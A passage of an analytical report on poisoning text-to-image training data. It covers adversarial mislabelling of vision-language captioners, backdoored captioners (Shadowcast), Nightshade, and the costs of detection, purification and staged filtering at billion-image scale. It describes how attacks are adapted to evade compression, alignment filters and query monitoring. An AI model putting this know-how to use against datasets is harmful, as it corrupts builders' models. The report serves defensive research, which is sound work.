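Both rows show the adaptive attack. Always picking the highest-scoring caption did nothing to prevent mislabelling, because the attack had made the false caption score well. Attack success was still lower than the 95% with CogVLM alone, probably because the same rule also chose better captions for the clean images. With random picking, the 38% is close to the one third expected if the attack fooled only one of the three captioners. The attack still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for a model trained on clean images under the same system.

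Picking one caption at random ignores whether the captions contradict each other, which is the most useful information. A builder could discard any image whose captioners name different main subjects. How well that works depends on how often one perturbation fools several captioners. The basic attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against captioners it wasn't made for. Wu and colleagues then tested a stronger version against captioners whose internal workings the attacker can't access, including two commercial services.

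| Captioner | Images mislabelled by the stronger attack |
|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 81% |
| CogVLM | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% |

If these errors were independent, at least two of the three open captioners would be wrong about the same image roughly 66% of the time, so a majority vote would usually return a false caption. All three would be wrong about 11% of the time, so requiring them all to agree would be a much better defence than voting. The real figures are probably worse, since an image that fools one captioner is more likely to fool another. Wu and colleagues think CogVLM resisted better because its image encoder differs more from those the attack was built on. For a builder, choosing captioners with different image encoders therefore matters more than having many of them.

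By that standard, the five captions per image in *i1* give no protection, because they all come from the same model. Several of the projects above use the openly available Qwen captioners. If these captioners process images in similar ways, an attacker who could fool one might poison several training sets with the same files. Wu and colleagues didn't test any Qwen captioner, so it is unknown how easily one could be fooled.

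Requiring agreement would also make the builder discard clean images. *CapProbe* (2026) evaluates captions by checking how many detailed questions about an image they contain answers to. Captions from Gemini 3.1 Pro had answers to about 74% of the questions, while those from GPT-4o had answers to only 36%. For both models, more than 90% of those answers were correct. Good captioners differ mainly in what they leave out, so a check for contradictions should ignore omissions. Otherwise it would flag a large part of any dataset.

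Real contradictions aren't proof of an attack either. Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026), in *VIVECaption*, point out that captioners also produce mismatched pairs without an attacker, by inventing objects and misreading scenes. Better captioners should make fewer such mistakes. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes one that checks the identity, number, attributes and positions of objects one by one before it writes the final text. These checks should reduce false alarms, but they may not stop adversarial mislabelling, because a captioner that rechecks an altered image is likely to rely on the same misleading features.

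### Commercial captioners and poisoned captioners

Using a commercial captioner doesn't remove the risk. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on images that had fooled the commercial services, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The stronger attack also withstood the defences that had worked on the basic one, though Wu and colleagues had not designed it to do so. It still caused 77% of images to be mislabelled after JPEG compression, and the alignment filter caught only 13% of its poisons at a 5% false-positive rate.

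The group reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft concluded that it had no security impact. That may be reasonable for the captioning service by itself, which only returns a wrong description of an odd image, but the harm occurs later, in someone else's text-to-image model.

An attacker can also poison the captioner's own training data. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this with as few as 50 images whose captions matched what a person would see. In one test, they tried to make a model mistake a car's "check engine" light for its low-fuel light. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) describes captioners with a similar fault, including one that sometimes described zebras as dogs.

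A captioner like that would write false captions for clean images, so a search for perturbations in the training set would find none. An alignment filter should still catch a plainly wrong noun, but perhaps not a misleading description. *Shadowcast* also tested poisons meant to make a model describe junk food as healthy, and such a caption could otherwise match the picture.

The usual way of choosing a captioner is unlikely to reveal that it is wrong about a single concept. Aubin and colleagues compared their candidates on 100 varied images, which is a sensible way to judge general quality, but that concept might not appear in any of them. To find the fault, a builder would have to test the captioner concept by concept, on images whose contents they already know.

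## What does detection or cleaning cost at billions of images?

Testing a captioner concept by concept is cheap because it takes only a few thousand images. Checking the training set itself costs much more. One extra second of GPU time per image adds up to 32 GPU-years over a billion images, or about $560,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. But most checks take far less than a second, and builders already pay for some of them.

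### Cost per billion images

Most of the figures below are calculated rather than measured. They assume a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, and rents for $2 an hour. Each trillion operations per image then adds about 2,800 GPU-hours, or $5,600, per billion images.

| Check | Basis | GPU-hours per billion | Cost per billion | Already in many pipelines? |
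|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, ViT-L/14 | Arithmetic: 0.18 trillion operations | 500 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Captioning, open model with 8 billion parameters | Arithmetic: 12 trillion operations | 33,000 | $67,000 | Yes |
| Captioning, commercial service | Price per caption | | $600,000 to $1.5 million | Yes, or an open model instead |
| Density scoring in random batches | Scaled up from a measured run | 430 | $870 | No |
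| Small trained detector | Arithmetic: 1 trillion operations, assumed | 2,800 | $5,600 | No |
| Exact nearest-neighbour search | Arithmetic: 1 trillion operations | 2,800 | $5,700 | Only for finding duplicates |
| Training loss at ten noise levels | Arithmetic: 8 trillion operations | 22,000 | $44,000 | No |
| Gradients at ten noise levels | Arithmetic: 24 trillion operations | 67,000 | $133,000 | No |

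Wu and colleagues give commercial prices of $0.60 per 1,000 captions for Microsoft's service and $1.50 for Google's. The estimate for an open captioner assumes it processes 600 pieces of image data and writes about 110 words per image. This estimate is probably too low because a model that writes one word at a time uses a GPU inefficiently.

The density row is scaled up from the run by Huang and colleagues described earlier. That run used smaller encoders than the ViT-L/14 in the first row but took almost as long per image. Reading and decoding the files probably took much of that time, so a real CLIP pass may also take longer than the table suggests. A builder can avoid repeating some of this work by running several checks while each image is in memory.

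The loss estimate assumes a denoiser about as large as the one in Stable Diffusion 2. A newer one with 20 billion parameters would take about 50 times as long, so a builder would want a small model for scoring. Computing gradients takes about three times as long as computing the loss, because the program also has to work backwards through the network. A denoiser with 870 million parameters produces 1.7 gigabytes of gradient per image at 16-bit precision, or 1.7 million terabytes for a billion images. The builder would have to compress each gradient heavily or reduce it to a score immediately.

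Nearest-neighbour search is the only check in the table whose compute grows with the square of the number of images. The estimate is for comparing every image with every other, using CLIP features of 512 numbers per image. Five billion images would take 25 times as long as one billion, unless the builder used an approximate search or compared images in random batches. An exact search using raw latents would take much longer, about 360,000 GPU-hours for a billion images, because each latent has 65,536 numbers.

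Wu and colleagues needed more than ten days on one A100 to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smallest of their models, from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. At the same rate per image, training on a billion pairs would take at least 480,000 GPU-hours and cost almost $1 million. Their run probably went through its data many times, so a large run would need less time per image. Even so, a trained detector would add perhaps 1% to the cost of training, and a loss pass about 5%.

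Anyone who can train a large model can therefore afford the cheap checks, but two of them, alignment scores and loss, miss more than half of Nightshade's poisons. A builder could instead clean every image, which requires no detector.

### Cleaning every image with DiffPure

DiffPure is a purification method for protecting image classifiers. It adds enough random noise to an image to drown out a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Unlike a latent diffusion model, this one works directly on pixels. Adding more noise destroys more of the perturbation, but also more of the real detail, which the model then has to invent.

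Wu and colleagues ran DiffPure on every image in a fine-tuning set, including clean images and those altered by the adaptive version of adversarial mislabelling. After purification, the captioner mislabelled only 1.7% of the altered images. At that rate, if an attacker had placed 125 altered images in the set, about two would still have had the wrong caption.

However, the attack was optimised against only compression and the alignment filter, not DiffPure. The 1.7% therefore shows how well purification works against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

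Purifying 50,000 images took over 26 days on one Nvidia Titan RTX, or about 45 seconds per image. At that rate, a billion images would take more than 1,400 GPU-years. A GPU ten times as fast would still need about 140 years, which would cost $2.5 million at $2 an hour. That is more than any check in the table costs, although the largest companies could afford it.

Purification also made the captions worse, lowering their average CLIP similarity to the original images from 0.31 to 0.24. Dataset builders often drop pairs below 0.2, so Wu and colleagues estimate that builders would lose over 25% of the dataset, or 250 million images out of a billion. The alignment filter that Shan and colleagues tested discards 10% of clean images, which is already a lot for a filter. Cleaning every image could therefore lose more data than using a poor detector.

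None of these tests included Nightshade, which would make the loss of quality harder to avoid. Against adversarial mislabelling, a builder can caption the purified copy and then train on the original picture, because only the captioner is at risk. With Nightshade, the original picture corrupts the model, so the builder has to train on the purified copy. When Wu and colleagues trained one model on purified images and their new captions, it produced substantially worse pictures than a normal model.

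Cleaning images with ordinary JPEG compression is far cheaper. If compression takes ten milliseconds per image on one processor core, a billion images need about 2,800 core-hours, which costs very little. In the textual-inversion tests described earlier, compression undid much of an encoder attack's effect, but an attacker can plan for it, as in the adaptive mislabelling attack.

### Cleaning with image-to-image models

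Pleimling and colleagues propose a more convenient way to clean images, using any recent model that edits pictures from a written instruction. The open models in their study encode the image as a latent, add a little noise, and then remove it under a prompt such as "Denoise the image". A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls the amount of noise. The best settings ranged from 0.025 to 0.35, depending on which protection they were removing.

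The study covers eight cases and six protection schemes, which don't include Nightshade. Four of the cases allow a comparison with DiffPure. In the table, a structural similarity of 1 means the cleaned image is identical to the reference image.

| Protection | Still works after DiffPure | Still works after FLUX | Similarity after DiffPure | Similarity after FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable, against face manipulation | 52% | 24% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
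| PRC, a watermark | 28% | 26% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| VINE, a low-frequency watermark | 99% | 88% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| SIREN, for tracing training images | 10% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.79 |

FLUX removed more of the protection in every case and damaged the pictures less. It almost eliminated SIREN, which is the most relevant protection to poisoning because its perturbation has to survive fine-tuning and show up in the pictures the model generates.

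Pleimling and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, which is meant to stop models from copying a style. They then used a classifier to identify the style of the model's output. The right style was among the classifier's top three predictions 1.3% of the time after training on the protected images, and 74.6% of the time after training on images cleaned with FLUX. Even with the cleaned images, it was the top prediction only 4.1% of the time, so the cleaning may have restored the style only in part.

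Another reason to doubt that these results carry over to Nightshade is that latent image-to-image models start by encoding the picture. If Nightshade's perturbation works on that encoder, the model starts from a cat-like latent, and removing noise from it might sharpen the cat instead of restoring the dog. A builder should therefore choose a cleaner whose encoder differs from that of the model being trained. DiffPure avoids the problem because it has no latent encoder.

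The study doesn't give running times, but its description of FLUX allows a rough estimate. The model has 12 billion parameters. If it takes five denoising steps on a 512-by-512-pixel image, it needs about 180 trillion operations, which take about 1.8 seconds. A billion images would then take 500,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million. That is roughly the price of commercial captioning and comparable to the estimated cost of training a small model on the same images.

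GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, cleaned some of the images that the open models could not, but it costs much more. Pleimling and colleagues spent about $73 on it, apparently for a few hundred images. At around 20 cents per image, cleaning a billion images would cost about $200 million.

GPT-4o also redraws each picture as it cleans it. In a user study on pictures of cats, participants rated more than 80% of its results as better depictions of a cat than the results from never-protected images. In another case, given a picture of a white tiger with a crown, it returned a slightly different white tiger with a crown. These changes may be acceptable to someone copying a style from five pictures, but a builder who cleaned a billion images this way would be training mostly on another model's output. The MOSS-Image team deliberately removes such output from its dataset.

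Attackers may find cleaning harder to anticipate than filtering. Pleimling and colleagues put their denoiser inside the procedure that creates the UnGANable protection, to adapt the perturbations to it. Only 17% of the new perturbations survived, and a similar attempt with SIREN failed completely. However, the UnGANable test used only 17 images, and a different optimisation procedure might do better.

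### Subtracting the perturbation or changing the encoder

LightShed takes a different approach to cleaning. Its network already estimates the perturbation in order to decide whether to flag an image. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes, the same estimate $\hat\delta$ then gives a cleaned image by subtraction:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = \tilde{x} - \hat\delta = x + (\delta - \hat\delta)$$

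Here $\tilde{x}$ is the poisoned image, $x$ the original and $\delta$ the true perturbation. Removal therefore adds almost no compute beyond detection. It also does little harm to a clean image when the estimated perturbation is nearly blank, so a photograph flagged by mistake might lose some grain instead of being dropped from the dataset.

Whether the removal works depends on the leftover part, $\delta - \hat\delta$. It may be much smaller than the original perturbation and still move the latent, because the attacker chose $\delta$ for its effect on the latent, not its size. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively cleans Nightshade images.

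A later test of LightShed on Mist, by a group that includes one of LightShed's authors, was less encouraging. In the cat study by Pleimling and colleagues, 15 participants compared pictures from models trained on clean photographs with pictures from models trained on treated ones. They preferred the clean model's pictures in more than 85% of pairs when LightShed had been used to remove Mist from the other model's photographs, but showed no significant preference when Mist was left in. Removing Mist may therefore have made the photographs worse than leaving them alone, though the study had only 100 pairs for five kinds of treatment.

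A builder can also leave the images unchanged and use a hardened latent encoder. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* trained one that stopped Nightshade from changing the subjects a model draws. The paper points out that, unlike purification, this approach adds no running time. The builder trains the encoder once and then encodes the dataset as usual. Anyone who has already stored latents would have to recompute them, which would take perhaps 2,800 GPU-hours per billion images, and would need a denoiser that works with the new encoder.

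Of all the ways to clean a dataset, this one has the greatest tested effect on Nightshade for its cost. The main doubt is whether it would still work against attackers who know about the encoder. They could compute new perturbations against the encoder, though these would probably have to be larger or more visible.

### What the attacker pays

Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade takes 94 seconds of GPU time per image. An attacker can make the 300 dragon poisons in under eight hours on one GPU, for about $16 at the same rental price. Corrupting a model trained from scratch on 600 million images might require 12,500 poisons, which would take about two weeks to make and cost around $650.

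| Who pays | Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 300 Nightshade images | 8 |
| Attacker | 12,500 Nightshade images | 330 |
| Builder | CLIP scores for 600 million images | 300 |
| Builder | Trained detector on 600 million images | 1,700 |
| Builder | DiffPure on 600 million images | 7.5 million |

Purifying an image takes about half as long as poisoning one, but a builder without a detector has to purify every image in the training set, not just the ones the attacker chose to poison. To counter the 300 dragon poisons, the builder would spend nearly a million hours purifying images for each hour the attacker spent poisoning them.

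Making a commercial captioner mislabel images is just as cheap. Wu and colleagues used about five queries per image to check whether an attack had worked. At the 42% success rate against Microsoft's captioner, an attacker would need to try about 300 images to get 125 that work. The 1,500 queries would cost 90 cents. Wu and colleagues note that existing methods for detecting suspicious queries are designed for attacks that use thousands of queries per image and would miss one that needs five.

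These comparisons overstate the builder's disadvantage, because one filter works against many attackers. Scanning 600 million images takes the same amount of compute whether the poisons among them come from one person or ten thousand. With the trained detector, the builder uses 1,700 GPU-hours, which equals the combined total for about 210 attackers who each make 300 poisons. If protection tools are as popular as their download figures suggest, the builder may already be using less compute than all the attackers combined.

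That holds only while the filter recognises the attackers' methods. If attackers switch to a new tool, defenders have to train a new detector and scan the stored files again, at $5,600 per billion images under the table's assumptions. Writing a new tool also takes skilled work, so attackers and defenders are fairly evenly matched here.

Attackers also benefit from scale, because the same poisoned file can end up in every crawl, and each builder then has to scan it separately. Builders could avoid repeating the work by sharing results. Aubin and colleagues already include a latent with each image in their dataset, and a public dataset could include a detector's score in the same way. If a dataset lists only web addresses, each score would need to come with a fingerprint of the scanned file, because the image at an address can change.

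### Running the checks in stages

A builder can save most of the cost by running a cheap check on everything and expensive checks only on what it flags. Suppose stage $i$ costs $c_i$ per image, catches a share $r_i$ of the poisons that reach it, and passes a share $q_i$ of all images to the next stage. For $N$ images and three stages, the total cost $C$ and overall recall $R$ are

$$C = N\,(c_1 + q_1 c_2 + q_1 q_2 c_3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = r_1\, r_2\, r_3$$

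Checking images in stages quickly reduces the compute needed, but recall also falls quickly because a poison has to be flagged at every stage. If the first check misses a poison, the more accurate later checks never run on it.

Existing alignment scores miss too many poisons to select which images get a slower test, though that would be the most convenient design. The lowest-scoring tenth would include only 47% of Nightshade's poisons, so 159 of the 300 dragon poisons would remain in the dataset even if the slower test were perfect. With the loss filter as the slower test, about 234 would remain, if the two filters err independently. Discarding every image that either filter flags would catch far more poisons, but the loss filter would then have to run on every image.

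The first stage should instead have very high recall, and it can tolerate quite a few false positives. A trained detector meets these requirements, at least for known tools, and the following example uses the earlier figures for it of 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The second stage is the test suggested earlier, which measures how much the alignment score drops after encoding and decoding. Nobody has measured how well this test works, so its 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate are invented.

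| Stage | Images checked | GPU-hours | Clean images flagged | Poisons flagged | Poisons lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained detector | 600 million | 1,700 | 6 million | 297 | 3 |
| 2. Alignment before and after encoding | 6 million | 60 | 300,000 | 267 | 30 |
| 3. DiffPure on the remainder | 300,000 | 3,700 | | | Depends on the cleaning |

The whole procedure takes about 5,500 GPU-hours, compared with 7.5 million for purifying every image. It misses 33 poisons, 30 of them because of the second stage, which takes almost no compute but lowers recall.

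Whether this step is worthwhile depends on how much the builder values the clean images. The builder could instead discard everything the detector flags, which would remove 6 million clean images and leave only three poisons in the data. Adding the step would keep 5.7 million more clean images, but also 30 more poisons. Most builders could probably spare that 1% of their data if the loss is spread evenly across subjects.

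Multiplying the two stages' recalls may slightly underestimate their combined recall. Strongly perturbed images are probably easier for both stages to detect, so the poisons that the first stage flags might be easier than average for the second. A builder can check this by measuring the second stage's recall only on poisons that the first stage flags.

Searching by concept is another way to run the first stage with little compute. Selecting captions that contain "dragon" needs only a text search and no GPU, and it leaves 294,000 images. Almost any test is practical at that size. Computing gradients would take about 20 GPU-hours, and using a commercial captioner as a second check would cost between $180 and $440.

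The cost of detection also depends on where the detector runs in the pipeline. Aubin and colleagues kept only about one pair in 28, so a detector would cost far less at the end of their pipeline than at the start. It might be better to run it just before they remove duplicates across sources, because that step could then keep a clean copy of a picture and drop the poisoned one. This would add only 14% to the cost of the scan.

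### Discarding or cleaning the flagged images

Shan and colleagues argue that a builder who detects and discards Nightshade images gives the artists what they asked for, which is to keep their work out of the model after scrapers ignored their opt-outs. On this view, discarding the images is a partial success for Nightshade even though the poison does no damage, and artists lose only if the trainer can clean the images and use them anyway.

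Trainers could use LightShed to clean protected images. Its project page describes the last step as restoring the image to its unprotected form, and concludes that Glaze and Nightshade can't reliably prevent models from training on protected pictures. LightShed's developers don't recommend using it to clean training data. Foerster says in the University of Cambridge announcement that creatives need to know they are still at risk.

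For a builder who cares only about model quality, discarding is usually the better choice too. Discarding the 300,000 images still flagged after the second stage would remove only 0.05% of the dataset. Cleaning them is affordable, at about 2.5 cents each with DiffPure and perhaps a tenth of a cent with FLUX, but it may fail. If the builder cleans the 297 poisons that the first stage flags, and cleaning fails as often as FLUX did on UnGANable, 71 of them will still be harmful, which is more than the 50 that can be enough to poison SDXL. If the builder discards all the flagged images instead, only three poisons will remain in the dataset.

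LightShed's own detector is a poor way to check its cleaning, because it looks for the same pattern that the network has just subtracted. The builder would learn more by comparing the image's latent before and after cleaning. A large shift would suggest that the perturbation had been affecting training, although it wouldn't prove that the new latent is right.

Cleaning becomes more attractive than discarding when protected images make up most of what is available on a subject. If an illustrator runs Nightshade on an entire portfolio, discarding the protected images removes that illustrator's work from the training set. A trainer who wants the style then has to clean the images or license the originals, and Nightshade's designers hope cleaning will be expensive enough to make licensing worthwhile.

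Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Nightshade, expect the contest between attacks and defences to make training on scraped images more expensive. The estimates here only partly support that. Purifying every image would be expensive, but scanning for images poisoned with a known tool costs a few thousand dollars per billion images. If detectors keep up with new tools, most of the added cost will come from giving up images and updating the detectors, not from computing.
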